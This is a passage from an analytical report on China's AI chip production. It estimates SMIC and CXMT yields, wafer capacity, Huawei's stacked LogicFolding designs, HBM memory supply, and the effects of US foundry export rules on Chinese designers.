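| Near 40% | Huawei 910C, SMIC N+2 | Feb 2025 | Financial Times, two unnamed people | "Functional chips" |
| 20% | Cambricon 590 and 690, probably N+2 | Dec 2025 | Bloomberg | Not given |
| 60–70% | SMIC "5 nm", no die named | 2025 | Weibo tipster, disputed | Not given |

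On the Ascend 950's yield, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC's 7 nm-class process produces substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC's equivalents, but it doesn't give a percentage.

These numbers can be compared only after converting them into defect densities, which requires the die size. The next table gives the densities calculated with the Poisson formula, assuming that each number is a die yield and that every core must work.

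| Reported yield | Defects per cm² if the die is 137 mm² | If 400 mm² | If 665 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.17 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

A 20% yield on a 910C die and a 70% yield on a phone die both imply about 0.25 defects per cm². A 60% yield on the phone die would mean a higher defect density. So Cambricon's 20% yield does not show that SMIC is three times worse than TSMC's 2 nm line at 60%, unless the dies are about the same size.

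The definition of yield also matters, though less. If the 40% for the 910C counted finished accelerators, and packaging yield was 80%, as Epoch AI assumes, then die yield would have been 50% and the defect density 0.10 instead of 0.14.

At 0.26 defects per cm², the model gives the 910C a yield of 18%, close to the earlier report. At 0.13, it gives 42%, close to the later one. If the later report was right about SMIC's own dies, and if N+3 now has as few defects as N+2 had then, a wafer would supply about 42 Ascend 950s instead of 25. Both conditions are very uncertain, so the running example keeps 25, which may be pessimistic.

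### What a bad yield costs

A foundry normally charges for the whole wafer, dead dies included:

cost per good die = wafer price ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)

If a 7 nm wafer costs $10,000, as CSIS assumed, a working Kirin die costs about $31, an Ascend 950 die $200, and a 910C die about $700. The two logic dies in an Ascend 950 would then cost $400, or 2% of the $20,000 price that Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT. If N+3 wafers cost twice as much, the logic dies would still be only 4% of the price.

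The best argument that a subsidised buyer can ignore yield is that even if just 10% of the 950's dies worked, each accelerator would contain only about $1,400 of logic. Patel and colleagues make the same point about the older DUV machines that ASML could still sell to China. They write that these machines can produce 7 nm-class dies, and probably better ones, "if economics (throughput and yield) can be ignored or subsidized".

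But a subsidy pays for wafers only if a factory has the machines to process them. At 10% yield, Huawei would need about three and a half times as many wafers as at 35% to build the same number of accelerators. Those wafers would occupy lithography machines that export controls make hard to replace. Patel and colleagues say that improving yield raises production without taking capacity from other customers. They also report that SMIC has its best engineers working on yield, which suggests that it still matters despite state funding.

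The argument against ignoring yield is stronger, except when memory is the binding constraint. Then a low yield costs money without reducing output.

A defective 950 die found on the wafer wastes about $70 of processing, but a 950DT that fails after assembly wastes $400 of good logic and 144 GB of high-bandwidth memory. The memory is worth about $2,200 at the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI assumes for smuggled supplies.

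That difference casts some doubt on the usual reading of the Financial Times figure. If 40% was a die yield, the improvement from 20% cut the logic cost of each 910C by only about $625 at CSIS's wafer price. That saving alone seems too small to have made the Ascend line profitable. Higher sales may explain the profit, or wafers may have cost Huawei far more than $10,000. The 40% may also have been the yield of finished accelerators, in which case the improvement also saved a lot of memory.

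### LogicFolding

Huawei's long-term plan depends more on yield than anything it sells today. Since SMIC cannot shrink transistors much further without EUV, Huawei wants to stack one logic die on another and split circuits between them, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Hybrid bonding joins the two dies face to face by connecting thousands of tiny copper pads directly, without solder. Some signals then travel a short vertical distance instead of through a long wire across the die, which saves time and power.

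Tingbo He (2026) set out the method for Huawei in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, which reports that the first folded phone processor has 238 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, up from 155 million, on the same manufacturing process. The processor is the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Li (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*, calls the first commercial test of the idea.

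Two layers take twice the wafer area and hold 54% more transistors, so each transistor needs about 30% more silicon than before. Huawei's starting figure of 155 million is also well above the 113.4 million that STEEL Team and colleagues found for N+3. Huawei counts two transistors in each rectangle of gate pitch by cell height, while the STEEL measure averages over typical circuits. The 54% increase is therefore more informative than either of Huawei's totals.

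A two-die stack works only if both dies work. Epoch AI calculates that, at its assumed 70% yield, half of Kirin-size stacks would work, compared with about 1% of stacks made from 800 mm² dies. From this it derives a thirtyfold difference in production. The difference per pair of wafers is larger because more small dies fit on each wafer. Two wafers would yield about 225 working Kirin-size stacks, compared with one working stack of the large dies.

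Stacking doesn't add defects by itself. In the Poisson model, two layers joined without testing them first have the same yield as one flat die with their combined area. If Huawei split a 137 mm² phone die into two stacked layers of half the area, the yield would remain 70%, apart from bonding failures. Yield falls when stacking is used to build a chip with more total area, and joining untested layers wastes good dies by bonding them to bad ones that could have been discarded.

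That chance depends on the bonding method. Some machines place dies one at a time, using only those that have passed their tests. Others bond two whole wafers together, so a good die may be joined to a dead one that can't be swapped out. Epoch AI expects LogicFolding to rely mostly on whole-wafer machines. Both methods require precise alignment. Tingbo He says the connections are 1.5 thousandths of a millimetre apart and the permitted error is less than a third of that.

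The same paper reports a yield of "~100% with smart redundancy". It gives the number alongside failure rates for the vertical connections, so the number most likely describes the joining of the layers, not the share of finished processors that work. Fewer than 100 connections in a million fail, and spares replace 99.9% of those. At that upper limit, a stack with 100,000 connections would typically have ten failures. Almost no stack would survive without repair, but about 99% would survive with it. Spare connections cannot rescue a stack in which one of the logic dies was defective from the start.

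The Kirin 9050 Pro went on sale in October 2026, which proves that Huawei can make folded processors in commercial quantities. It is weaker evidence about stacked AI dies. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, describes a teardown in which the lower die was mostly cache and input-output circuits. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, compares the design with AMD's practice of stacking extra cache on a processor. Cache tolerates defects well because designers can include spare rows, so this design lowers yield much less than stacking two layers of computing cores would. Huawei calls this version conservative and says it folded only certain critical paths.

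Huawei put the processor in the Mate 90 Pro Max, priced at 9,499 yuan, but used other Kirin chips in the Mate 90 and Mate 90 Pro (Chu, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*). Limited supply or high cost could explain this, but so could ordinary marketing.

The first folded accelerator, the Ascend 990, should follow around 2030, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*. An AI die is harder to fold than a phone die, both because of its size and because it gives off hundreds of watts instead of about ten, and the heat from one layer has to escape past the other.

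Huawei has not published the size of the 990's dies, but the Ascend 950's dies illustrate the problem. At 0.26 defects per cm², two wafers supply 50 accelerators when the packaging firm tests the dies and mounts good ones side by side. If Huawei fused the same two wafers face to face, only about 18 of the 143 stacks would have two good dies. SMIC would have to halve its defect density to get 50 working stacks, even if bonding ruined none.

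## Wafer capacity and who gets it

Yield determines how many accelerators Huawei gets from each wafer. Total output also depends on *W*, the number of wafers available for accelerators. *W* depends on the capacity of China's advanced factories and on how much of that capacity goes to phone processors and other products. Estimates of the capacity differ by more than a factor of two. The split among customers is even harder to estimate, because SMIC doesn't publish it and the government influences it.

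### Capacity, starts, utilisation and cycle time

Installed capacity is the number of wafers a factory could process each month with the machines it has, while wafer starts are the number it actually begins. Analysts quote both in wafer starts per month (wspm), so they are easy to confuse. Utilisation is the share of its capacity that a factory uses. SMIC calculates it by dividing the wafers it produced in a quarter by its own estimate of that quarter's capacity, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's results. A factory with a capacity of 20,000 wspm and 90% utilisation produces about 18,000 wafers a month.

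SMIC reports a total capacity of 1,116,800 wafers a month for the third quarter of 2026, measured in 8-inch equivalents. Advanced lines use 12-inch (300 mm) wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so SMIC's total equals about 496,000 12-inch wafers a month. Advanced production of 45,000 12-inch wafers a month would therefore take up 9% of SMIC's capacity. Dividing by the published total without converting it would give 4%.

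Cycle time is the time from starting a wafer to finishing the product, which JP Morgan estimates at about eight months for an accelerator. A long cycle time doesn't reduce monthly output once the pipeline is full, because as much comes out each month as goes in, but it does delay the effect of any change. Accelerators that Huawei finishes in December contain dies that SMIC started in about April. Engineers also learn more slowly, because after adjusting an early step they have to wait months to see how the finished dies turn out.

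### Extra exposures use up machine time

For any type of machine in the factory:

wafers per month = machines × hours worked × wafers per hour ÷ passes per wafer

Suppose a lithography machine exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs for 600 hours a month, for a total of 120,000 exposures. If every wafer needs 60 exposures, roughly the number of layers in SMIC's 7 nm process, one machine can support 2,000 wafers a month and five can support 10,000. If a denser process needs 80 exposures, the same five machines can support only 7,500.

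Multiple patterning therefore lowers both a foundry's wafer output and its yield. In the example in the yield section, 20 extra exposures cut the Ascend 950's die yield from 35% to 25%. With a quarter fewer wafers as well, the five machines would supply only 53% as many good dies as before.

Real factories have more flexibility than this, because older machines can print the coarser layers and leave the best ones for the finest patterns. Spacer techniques also shift some work to deposition and etching machines, so lithography isn't always the bottleneck. But a capacity figure applies only to a particular process. If SMIC moved a line from N+2 to a process with more steps, the same machines could produce thousands fewer wafers a month.

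### 20,000 wafers a month or 45,000?

Two estimates dominate discussion of China's capacity to make advanced chips. One is from Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who call it conservative. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reports the other, which came from unnamed people who spoke to the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei.

| | Patel and colleagues | Nikkei Asia |
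|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | February 2026 |
| Starting point | 45,000 wspm at the end of 2025 | Under 20,000 wafers "currently" |
| Growth | 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027 | 100,000 in one to two years, 500,000 more by 2030 |
| Factories | SMIC only | All of China |
| Processes | 7 nm and below | 7 nm-class and 5 nm-class |
| Quantity | Capacity | Output, though capacity for the 2030 target |

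Nikkei Asia gives no period for its wafer counts, and neither does TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), which relayed them. The counts have to be monthly, because Huawei's phone processors alone would take about 109,000 wafers a year. That estimate uses the rate of about 30 million processors a year that Huawei was shipping by early 2024, and CSIS's figures of 550 dies per wafer and a 50% yield.

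Both figures cover the same processes, but one is for the whole country and the other is for SMIC alone. That makes the gap harder to explain, because the national total should be larger than SMIC's share of it.

SMIC's high utilisation makes it unlikely that the estimates differ because one source counted capacity and the other output, which would mean that more than 25,000 wspm stood idle. SMIC reported utilisation of 97.3% in the third quarter of 2026 and 95.8% a year earlier, according to 文 (2026), in *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*. If SMIC had 60,000 advanced wspm in 2026 and used only 20,000, the idle 40,000 would be 8% of its total capacity, and utilisation could not exceed 92%. However, SMIC may leave unfinished lines out of its capacity figure. It may also run older products on machines that could make 7 nm-class dies. Most of those machines can make either, so Patel and colleagues may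 have counted all the machines that could make 7 nm-class dies, while Nikkei's sources counted only those doing so.

Revenue gives another rough check. At the $10,000 per wafer that CSIS assumed, 60,000 advanced wafers a month would bring in $1.8 billion a quarter, or 56% of SMIC's revenue. Phones, computers and tablets made up about a third of its wafer revenue. SMIC doesn't say which category contains AI accelerators, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests the actual number is lower than 60,000.

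The products that Huawei is known to sell would fit within 20,000 wafer starts per month (wspm). Thirty million phone processors a year need about 7,800 wspm at the yield assumed in the running example. Epoch AI's median estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 needs about 6,300, if they are all 950s. The total is about 14,000, which leaves room for Cambricon and a few others. If yields were half as good, Huawei alone would need 28,000.

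The 20,000 figure looks like the better estimate of what China's advanced lines were producing at the start of 2026, and 45,000 may be a fair estimate of what SMIC could produce if it had reason to switch its machines to advanced production. Neither figure can be checked directly. An executive told Nikkei Asia that SMIC doesn't describe any of its facilities as "advanced".

### What 10,000 wafers a month can supply

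The running example assumes that SMIC gives Ascend 950 dies 10,000 wspm, which is half of Nikkei's upper limit or a sixth of what Patel and colleagues expected for 2026. A year's production is 120,000 wafers. At 50 good dies per wafer, two dies per accelerator and a packaging yield of 80%:

120,000 × 50 ÷ 2 × 0.8 = 2.4 million accelerators a year

That is an upper limit, because it assumes enough memory for every one of them. With dies the size of the 910C's, the same capacity allows about 0.7 million, because each wafer yields only 14 good dies. Huawei's smaller die therefore adds as much output as increasing its wafer supply from 10,000 to about 36,000 wspm would have with the old design.

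Patel and colleagues write that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafer starts per month to make "millions of Ascend die per month". They presumably mean per year, because a wafer holds about 80 dies of the 910C's size, so 20,000 wafers hold 1.6 million, including defective ones. At 14 good dies per wafer, that capacity would produce 280,000 good dies a month, or 3.4 million a year.

A long cycle time reduces what an expansion adds in its first year. If SMIC doubled the allocation to 20,000 wspm on January 1, then with JP Morgan's eight-month cycle time, Huawei would keep finishing 200,000 accelerators a month until the end of August and 400,000 a month after that. It would finish 3.2 million that year, a third more than without the expansion, although SMIC would have started twice as many wafers. Likewise, if all wafer starts stopped on January 1, Huawei would still finish 1.6 million accelerators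 by the end of August. Output in the first year of a new export control would therefore come mostly from wafers that SMIC started before the control took effect.

### New lines at Hua Hong and Huawei

China's second-largest foundry, Hua Hong, used to make only older kinds of chips. *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, a German report by heise based on Reuters, says Hua Hong can now make 7 nm-class dies and expects to process several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Huawei helped with the process, and the accelerator designer Biren plans to use the line.

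If "several thousand" means 5,000 and Hua Hong matched the yields in the running example, the line could supply dies for 1.2 million accelerators of the 950's size a year. Hua Hong probably won't reach those yields soon. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing processes to Hua Hong, and heise considers it plausible that the new line uses SMIC's 7 nm process. Using SMIC's process could save years of development, but Hua Hong's engineers would still have to find the sources of defects in their own factory.

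Factories linked to Huawei could add more capacity, though the evidence about them is thinner. According to TrendForce's *SMIC 1H25 Net Profit Rises 35.6%* (2025), the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that a factory dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year and two more in 2026. At full production, the three could together produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei owns and operates these factories. They estimate it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, after buying almost none two years earlier.

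Six months after the Financial Times report, Nikkei Asia described companies at an earlier stage. PengXinWei had become a research base with pilot lines for test production. Dongguan Guangmao Technologies, founded in late 2023 with support from Huawei and the city of Dongguan, was still aiming to make chips below 10 nm. These may not be the same three factories, but a national output of under 20,000 wafers makes it unlikely that large new factories were already running. Spending on equipment is good evidence that Huawei intends to make its own dies, but weaker evidence of when, because a factory can take years to go from installing machines to producing in volume.

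The government's targets are much higher. Reaching 100,000 wspm would require a fivefold increase in one to two years. The additional 500,000 wspm by 2030 would be slightly more than SMIC's total capacity today for all chips. At 60 exposures per wafer, that addition would require 250 of the hypothetical lithography machines described above. Nikkei Asia itself doubts that China can expand so quickly while export controls limit its access to equipment.

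### Foreign machines, spare parts and domestic lithography

China can't buy EUV machines, but much of the equipment for a 7 nm-class line has been easier to get. Patel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that China could still import ASML's older 1980i lithography machines, even for certain SMIC facilities, a year after the Dutch government began requiring export licenses for them. ASML is not allowed to sell China its most precise DUV machines. According to heise, the limit is an alignment accuracy of 1.5 nm, while the best machines now achieve less than 1 nm. The difference matters most for multiple patterning.

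Gaps between countries' export controls have also helped Chinese factories stockpile equipment. When the United States announces a control, Japan and the Netherlands often follow about six months later or not at all. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese companies use the interval to place rush orders for several years' worth of equipment, and Japanese suppliers charge extra for the speed. Patel and colleagues add that neither Japan nor the Netherlands has a matching control on re-exports, so restricted machines can reach China through a third country.

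A stockpile of machines also needs a supply of parts. Lithography machines wear out components and drift out of alignment, and the manufacturers' engineers normally maintain them. If missing parts or expertise cut a machine's running time from 600 hours a month to 400, the factory loses a third of that machine's capacity. Controls on servicing could therefore reduce output from factories that already have all the machines they need, whereas controls on new machines can only limit growth. The October 2022 rule restricted American engineers' help to advanced factories, but companies elsewhere can still supply many parts. Patel and colleagues cite VAT Group, a Swiss supplier of components for chipmaking machines, which no equivalent control covers.

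SMIC's 97.3% utilisation shows no sign of a parts shortage, but it would be a poor indicator of one. The company measures utilisation against its own estimate of capacity, which might exclude machines that have been broken for a long time.

Chinese companies are trying to replace foreign chipmaking machines. SiCarrier, a toolmaker created by Huawei, has raised $2.8 billion, and the former memory manufacturer JHICC lets domestic firms test new equipment on a working production line. Mark Li, an analyst at Bernstein Research, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese toolmakers had made meaningful progress except in lithography.

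Chinese lithography has improved too, but for coarser chip layers, where improvement is less useful. In November 2026, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) exhibited a model of a new "dry" lithography machine. The company says that several units have worked on production lines for logic and memory, contributing to more than 10 million wafers, and that they run more than 92% of the time, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), a report in China's state-run Global Times. A dry machine has air between its lens and the wafer. The DUV machines that print the finest layers of a 7 nm-class die have water there, which lets them resolve smaller details. SMEE's machine can't print those layers, but it could print coarser ones and so free some ASML machines for finer layers.

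heise puts China's own lithography at the 28 nm generation. Moving from there to 7 nm-class production takes more than adding exposures, because a machine has to place every pattern accurately enough to line up with the others, wafer after wafer. Until a Chinese machine can do that in volume, the number of advanced wafers depends largely on the foreign lithography machines already in the country and the ones it can still import.

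### Phones against accelerators

Phone processors and accelerators compete for the same wafers, and SMIC has favoured phones because they were better business. Die size explains much of this. A wafer yields about 321 good phone dies, enough for about $225,000 of phone sales at an assumed $700 each. With dies the size of the 910C's, a wafer yields enough for only five or six finished accelerators, worth about $112,000 at $20,000 each. With the Ascend 950's smaller dies, it yields enough for 20, worth $400,000 at the same price.

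The ranking is based on sales, not profit, and both products contain many other expensive parts. Still, the switch to smaller dies reverses the ranking, so Huawei now has a commercial reason to move wafers from phones to accelerators if it can get the memory. The 7,800 wspm that its phones need could produce about 1.9 million 950s a year.

Patel and colleagues think there is also no strategic reason to make so many phone processors in China. Xiaomi and Oppo have TSMC make theirs, so China would not run out of phones if SMIC made fewer. Huawei might disagree, because it can't use TSMC and phones are one of its main businesses.

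SMIC's accounts are consistent with some shift from phone chips to AI chips. Phones brought in 14.3% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21.5% a year earlier, while the share from computers and tablets rose from 15.2% to 18.3%. Because total revenue grew by a third, revenue from phones fell by only about a tenth. The phone category also includes simpler components that SMIC makes on older lines, so the change doesn't show that wafers moved from Kirin to Ascend.

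### Who decides, and what SMIC charges

*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate problem for China's AI chip industry than the industry's ability to design chips. SMIC can't give all 15 designers the capacity they want. Central and local governments help determine how much each one gets, according to two people who spoke to Nikkei Asia, so capacity doesn't simply go to the highest bidder. Huawei receives the most support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Sugon, with Moore Threads and MetaX among the others.

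State rationing can concentrate scarce wafers on the designer with the best product or the largest order, or keep a favoured company supplied when another would use them better. Nikkei's sources didn't explain how officials choose, so it is hard to say which happens more. The ranking makes the smaller designers' output depend partly on political decisions. Donnie Teng, an analyst at Nomura Securities, told Nikkei that their future was "closely tied" to how well local manufacturers could support them.

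If Huawei moves production to its own factories, SMIC will have more room for Cambricon, MetaX and Biren, as both TrendForce and Patel and colleagues expect. China's total compute would still grow only by what the new factories add, because giving Huawei's SMIC wafers to other chip designers mostly changes who gets them.

SMIC has had no trouble selling its wafers. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that revenue passed $3 billion for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, when utilisation was 93.7% and the company told customers to expect "fairer pricing". In the third quarter, revenue rose to $3.19 billion and gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, reached 29.9%, up from 22.0% a year earlier. High utilisation helped margins because depreciation and similar charges, which make up about 42% of SMIC's cost of sales, barely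 change when a factory makes more wafers.

The price rises were smaller than the headlines suggested. 第一财经's *中芯国际赵海军：三季度平均晶圆单价环比提升1.8%* (2026) reports that SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said newly negotiated prices were taking effect in batches and the average wafer price had risen 1.8% in the quarter. 凤凰网 calculates an average of about $1,008 per 8-inch equivalent, 11% more than a year earlier. Both averages also rise when customers switch to more expensive kinds of wafer, so the 1.8% may overstate the increase for any one product.

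These results cover the whole company, and most of SMIC's wafers are not made at 7 nm. Zhao attributed the unexpectedly strong quarter to power-management chips, specialised memory and controllers that go into AI equipment alongside the accelerators. Demand for those chips alone could fill SMIC's capacity, so its accounts are much stronger evidence of a general shortage of Chinese foundry capacity than of a specific shortage of accelerator wafers. The better evidence of a shortage on the advanced lines is that designers are queuing for capacity and the government is involved in rationing it.

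SMIC said in November that supply for AI chips would stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). Zhao described an industry view that the shortage would be severe in 2027 and last until the middle or second half of 2028. SMIC has an interest in predicting a shortage while it negotiates prices. It has been moving capacity towards Chinese customers, who supplied 90.8% of its third-quarter revenue, according to Ma.

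### TSMC and Samsung under the US foundry rules

Some Chinese designers avoided the queue at SMIC by having their dies made abroad. Some AI chip designers had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until November 19, 2026, a source told Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). They used exceptions in a US rule from January 2025.

The United States wrote that rule after Huawei had obtained its millions of Ascend dies from TSMC through intermediaries. A foundry can't easily tell what a customer will do with a die, so the rule puts the burden of proof on the seller. When a foundry or a packaging company wants to export a logic chip made on a 16 nm, 14 nm or newer process, the US government presumes that it is a restricted data-centre chip. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains that the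 seller could overcome this presumption in three ways:

1. An "approved" or "authorized" designer attests that the chip falls below the performance limit.
2. The foundry packages the chip outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that it has few enough transistors.
3. A packaging company on a US list of approved firms does the packaging and makes the same kind of attestation.

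Without a licence, the usual limit is 30 billion transistors in the whole package. For chips without HBM, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. At the density of TSMC's N6 process, 30 billion transistors fill about 280 mm², roughly a third of the Ascend 950's logic area. A Chinese designer could therefore use TSMC without a licence to make a modest accelerator, but could not openly do so to make one that competed with Huawei's.

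Companies had to comply from January 31, 2025, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). After April 13, 2026, authorized designer status lasted only 180 days and required an application to become an approved designer, according to the American law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on November 19 and mostly concerns computing power rented from data centres abroad. Its section on foundries bars designers in China and several other countries from the two routes that relied on counting transistors, leaving them only the route for approved or authorized designers. Designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil face the same restriction, according to the Korean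 report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). Otherwise, Chinese companies could set up a subsidiary in South-East Asia and order chips just under the transistor limit. The restriction also applies to designers whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of the listed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

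No mainland Chinese company is on the US list of approved designers, so in practice a Chinese designer now needs an export licence for almost any advanced chip made abroad. TSMC ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nm and below unless the customer gets a licence. It will generally limit these customers to its 28 nm and 40 nm processes, and only for chips that use neither HBM nor advanced packaging. It will also check their parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes.

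Samsung has paused some shipments too. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) reports that the Financial Times named ByteDance and Baidu's chip business, Kunlun, as Samsung's Chinese customers. The pause doesn't cover everything these companies buy, and neither Samsung nor TSMC has disclosed how many wafers are involved, so it is too early to say how much compute the rule removes.

Designers who lose access to TSMC or Samsung would have to redesign their chips to switch to SMIC, which can take a year or more, and then compete for wafers that the government already rations. Unless SMIC has spare capacity, each foreign wafer lost this way reduces China's total supply.

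TSMC's new checks on customers could also leave Huawei with fewer wafers for accelerators. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has used shell companies to have TSMC make its server processors and the switches that link its Ascend chips together. If TSMC catches such orders, Huawei will have to make those parts in China, on lines that could otherwise make accelerators.

Phone chips pose the same problem on a larger scale. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) reports that the rule covers chips for phones, televisions and cars because foundries can no longer rely on a customer's specifications to show that a chip is harmless. Xiaomi can still buy phone processors from MediaTek, a Taiwanese company on the approved list, but its own processor designs now face the presumption. An industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license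 consumer phone chips, though the delays could seriously disrupt production. Without licences, Chinese phone makers that want to keep using their own designs will have to ask SMIC for wafers, and Patel and colleagues' argument that SMIC can safely make fewer phone chips will be much weaker.

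## Memory and packaging: when another input sets the limit

The 10,000 wafers a month in the running example would give Huawei enough logic dies for 2.4 million Ascend 950s a year. Huawei would also need enough memory for those chips, because logic and memory are complements, meaning each is useful only with the other.

An accelerator running a language model has to read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory for each token (a word or part of a word) it generates. If the weights fill 80 GB, the 950DT, whose memory delivers 4 TB a second, can read them 50 times a second and so generate at most 50 tokens a second for one user. Doubling the chip's logic without changing its memory would not raise that limit.

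### Thirteen million foreign stacks

Chinese buyers bought 13 million HBM stacks before the December 2024 rule took full effect, and Patel and colleagues trace 11.4 million of them to Samsung, which had struggled to sell HBM to Western accelerator makers. About 7 million of those stacks arrived in the month between the rule's announcement and its compliance deadline. A 910C uses eight stacks, so at an 80% packaging yield that month's deliveries could equip 700,000 accelerators, more than Huawei's total 910C output in 2025.

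Epoch AI estimates what was left at the start of 2026 like this:

- Huawei received 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks of 16 GB each.
- It used 1.5 million of them for 300,000 of the older 910Bs, which take four stacks each, counting the packages that failed.
- It used another 6.1 million for 610,000 910Cs.
- The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

Epoch AI raises the last figure to 430,000 because it assumes smuggled HBM replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. On this estimate, the stockpile runs out during 2026. Patel and colleagues had expected a shortage by the end of 2025.

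The smuggling figure is speculative. Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday. According to Patel and colleagues, these companies supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached. Chinese buyers could then remove the memory and use it in domestic accelerators.

Huawei can use little of the stockpile in its newest product, the 950DT. Most of it is HBM2E, an older generation, in 16 GB stacks, while each of the 950DT's four memory positions needs a faster stack of at least 24 GB. Huawei can use the old stacks to keep making 910Cs, but for the 950DT it needs newly made HBM or smuggled stacks of a later generation.

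### Why CXMT makes so little HBM

CXMT has plenty of wafers. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that it will soon have nearly as much wafer capacity as Micron, the American memory maker. It uses very little of that capacity for HBM:

| End of year | CXMT wafers for HBM (wspm) | All CXMT wafers (wspm) | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 265,000 | 2% |
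| 2026 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 420,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20% |

CXMT has a good commercial reason to make ordinary DRAM rather than HBM. Ordinary DRAM is so scarce worldwide that the company's average selling price more than quadrupled over three quarters, and its operating margin reached about 70% in early 2026. A wafer of ordinary DRAM also holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer for HBM. Wang and colleagues include government pressure in their forecast because CXMT would otherwise have little reason to move so many wafers to HBM. The prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing allocates 29.5 billion yuan and doesn't mention HBM.

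Equipment is a further obstacle. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that CXMT could make tens of millions of stacks with less than half its wafers, but had not yet installed the tools to convert its lines. Export controls cover some of these tools. Patel and colleagues added that CXMT could still buy machines from Japan to make the vertical connections through each die, and could run older bonding machines more slowly without much extra cost.

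Yield also limits the memory supply. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of CXMT's dies for HBM3, the generation after HBM2E, pass their tests and that 70% of the memory survives stacking and packaging, so only about 25% of the dies end up in finished memory. If every layer in an eight-high stack carries the same risk, a 70% yield means each layer succeeds about 96% of the time. At that rate, only 59% of twelve-high stacks would survive. This may be why Epoch AI expects the first 950DTs to carry 96 GB, in four eight-high stacks, rather than the advertised 144 GB.

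At the end of August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, an improved version of HBM3. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called this risk production, meaning early runs before a process is fully proven, and said mass production could follow in 2027.

Reuters' *Exclusive-China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported in October, citing two unnamed people, that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Its yield was 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In testing, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E.

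The 20–30% yield is close to what Wang and colleagues assumed for the easier HBM3, so CXMT may be doing slightly better than they expected. It is unclear whether the figure is for single dies or finished stacks. If it is for dies, the yield of finished stacks would be lower because some are lost in stacking. Either way, production that starts in November or December is too late for accelerators finished in 2026.

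Huawei is also designing its own HBM. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company's researchers will present a stack with a 4,096-bit interface at a chip conference in February 2027. That interface is twice as wide as that of HBM4, the newest generation on sale. Bandwidth is the number of data wires multiplied by the speed of each. With 4,096 wires running at 2 gigabits per second, a stack could deliver 1 TB a second, as much as each of the 950DT's four stacks. A standard HBM3E stack has 1,024 wires and would need 8 gigabits per second from each to match that, so Huawei's design could use slower DRAM.

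The drawback is again yield. The design joins five layers by bonding whole wafers, so the maker can't discard bad dies first. If 80% of the dies on each layer worked, only 33% of the stacks would have five good dies, and the rest would be unusable unless the design could tolerate faults. A conference paper is evidence of capability, but supply will depend on how many wafers a memory maker commits to the design.

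### From memory wafers to accelerators

Epoch AI converts the CXMT forecast into accelerators in several steps:

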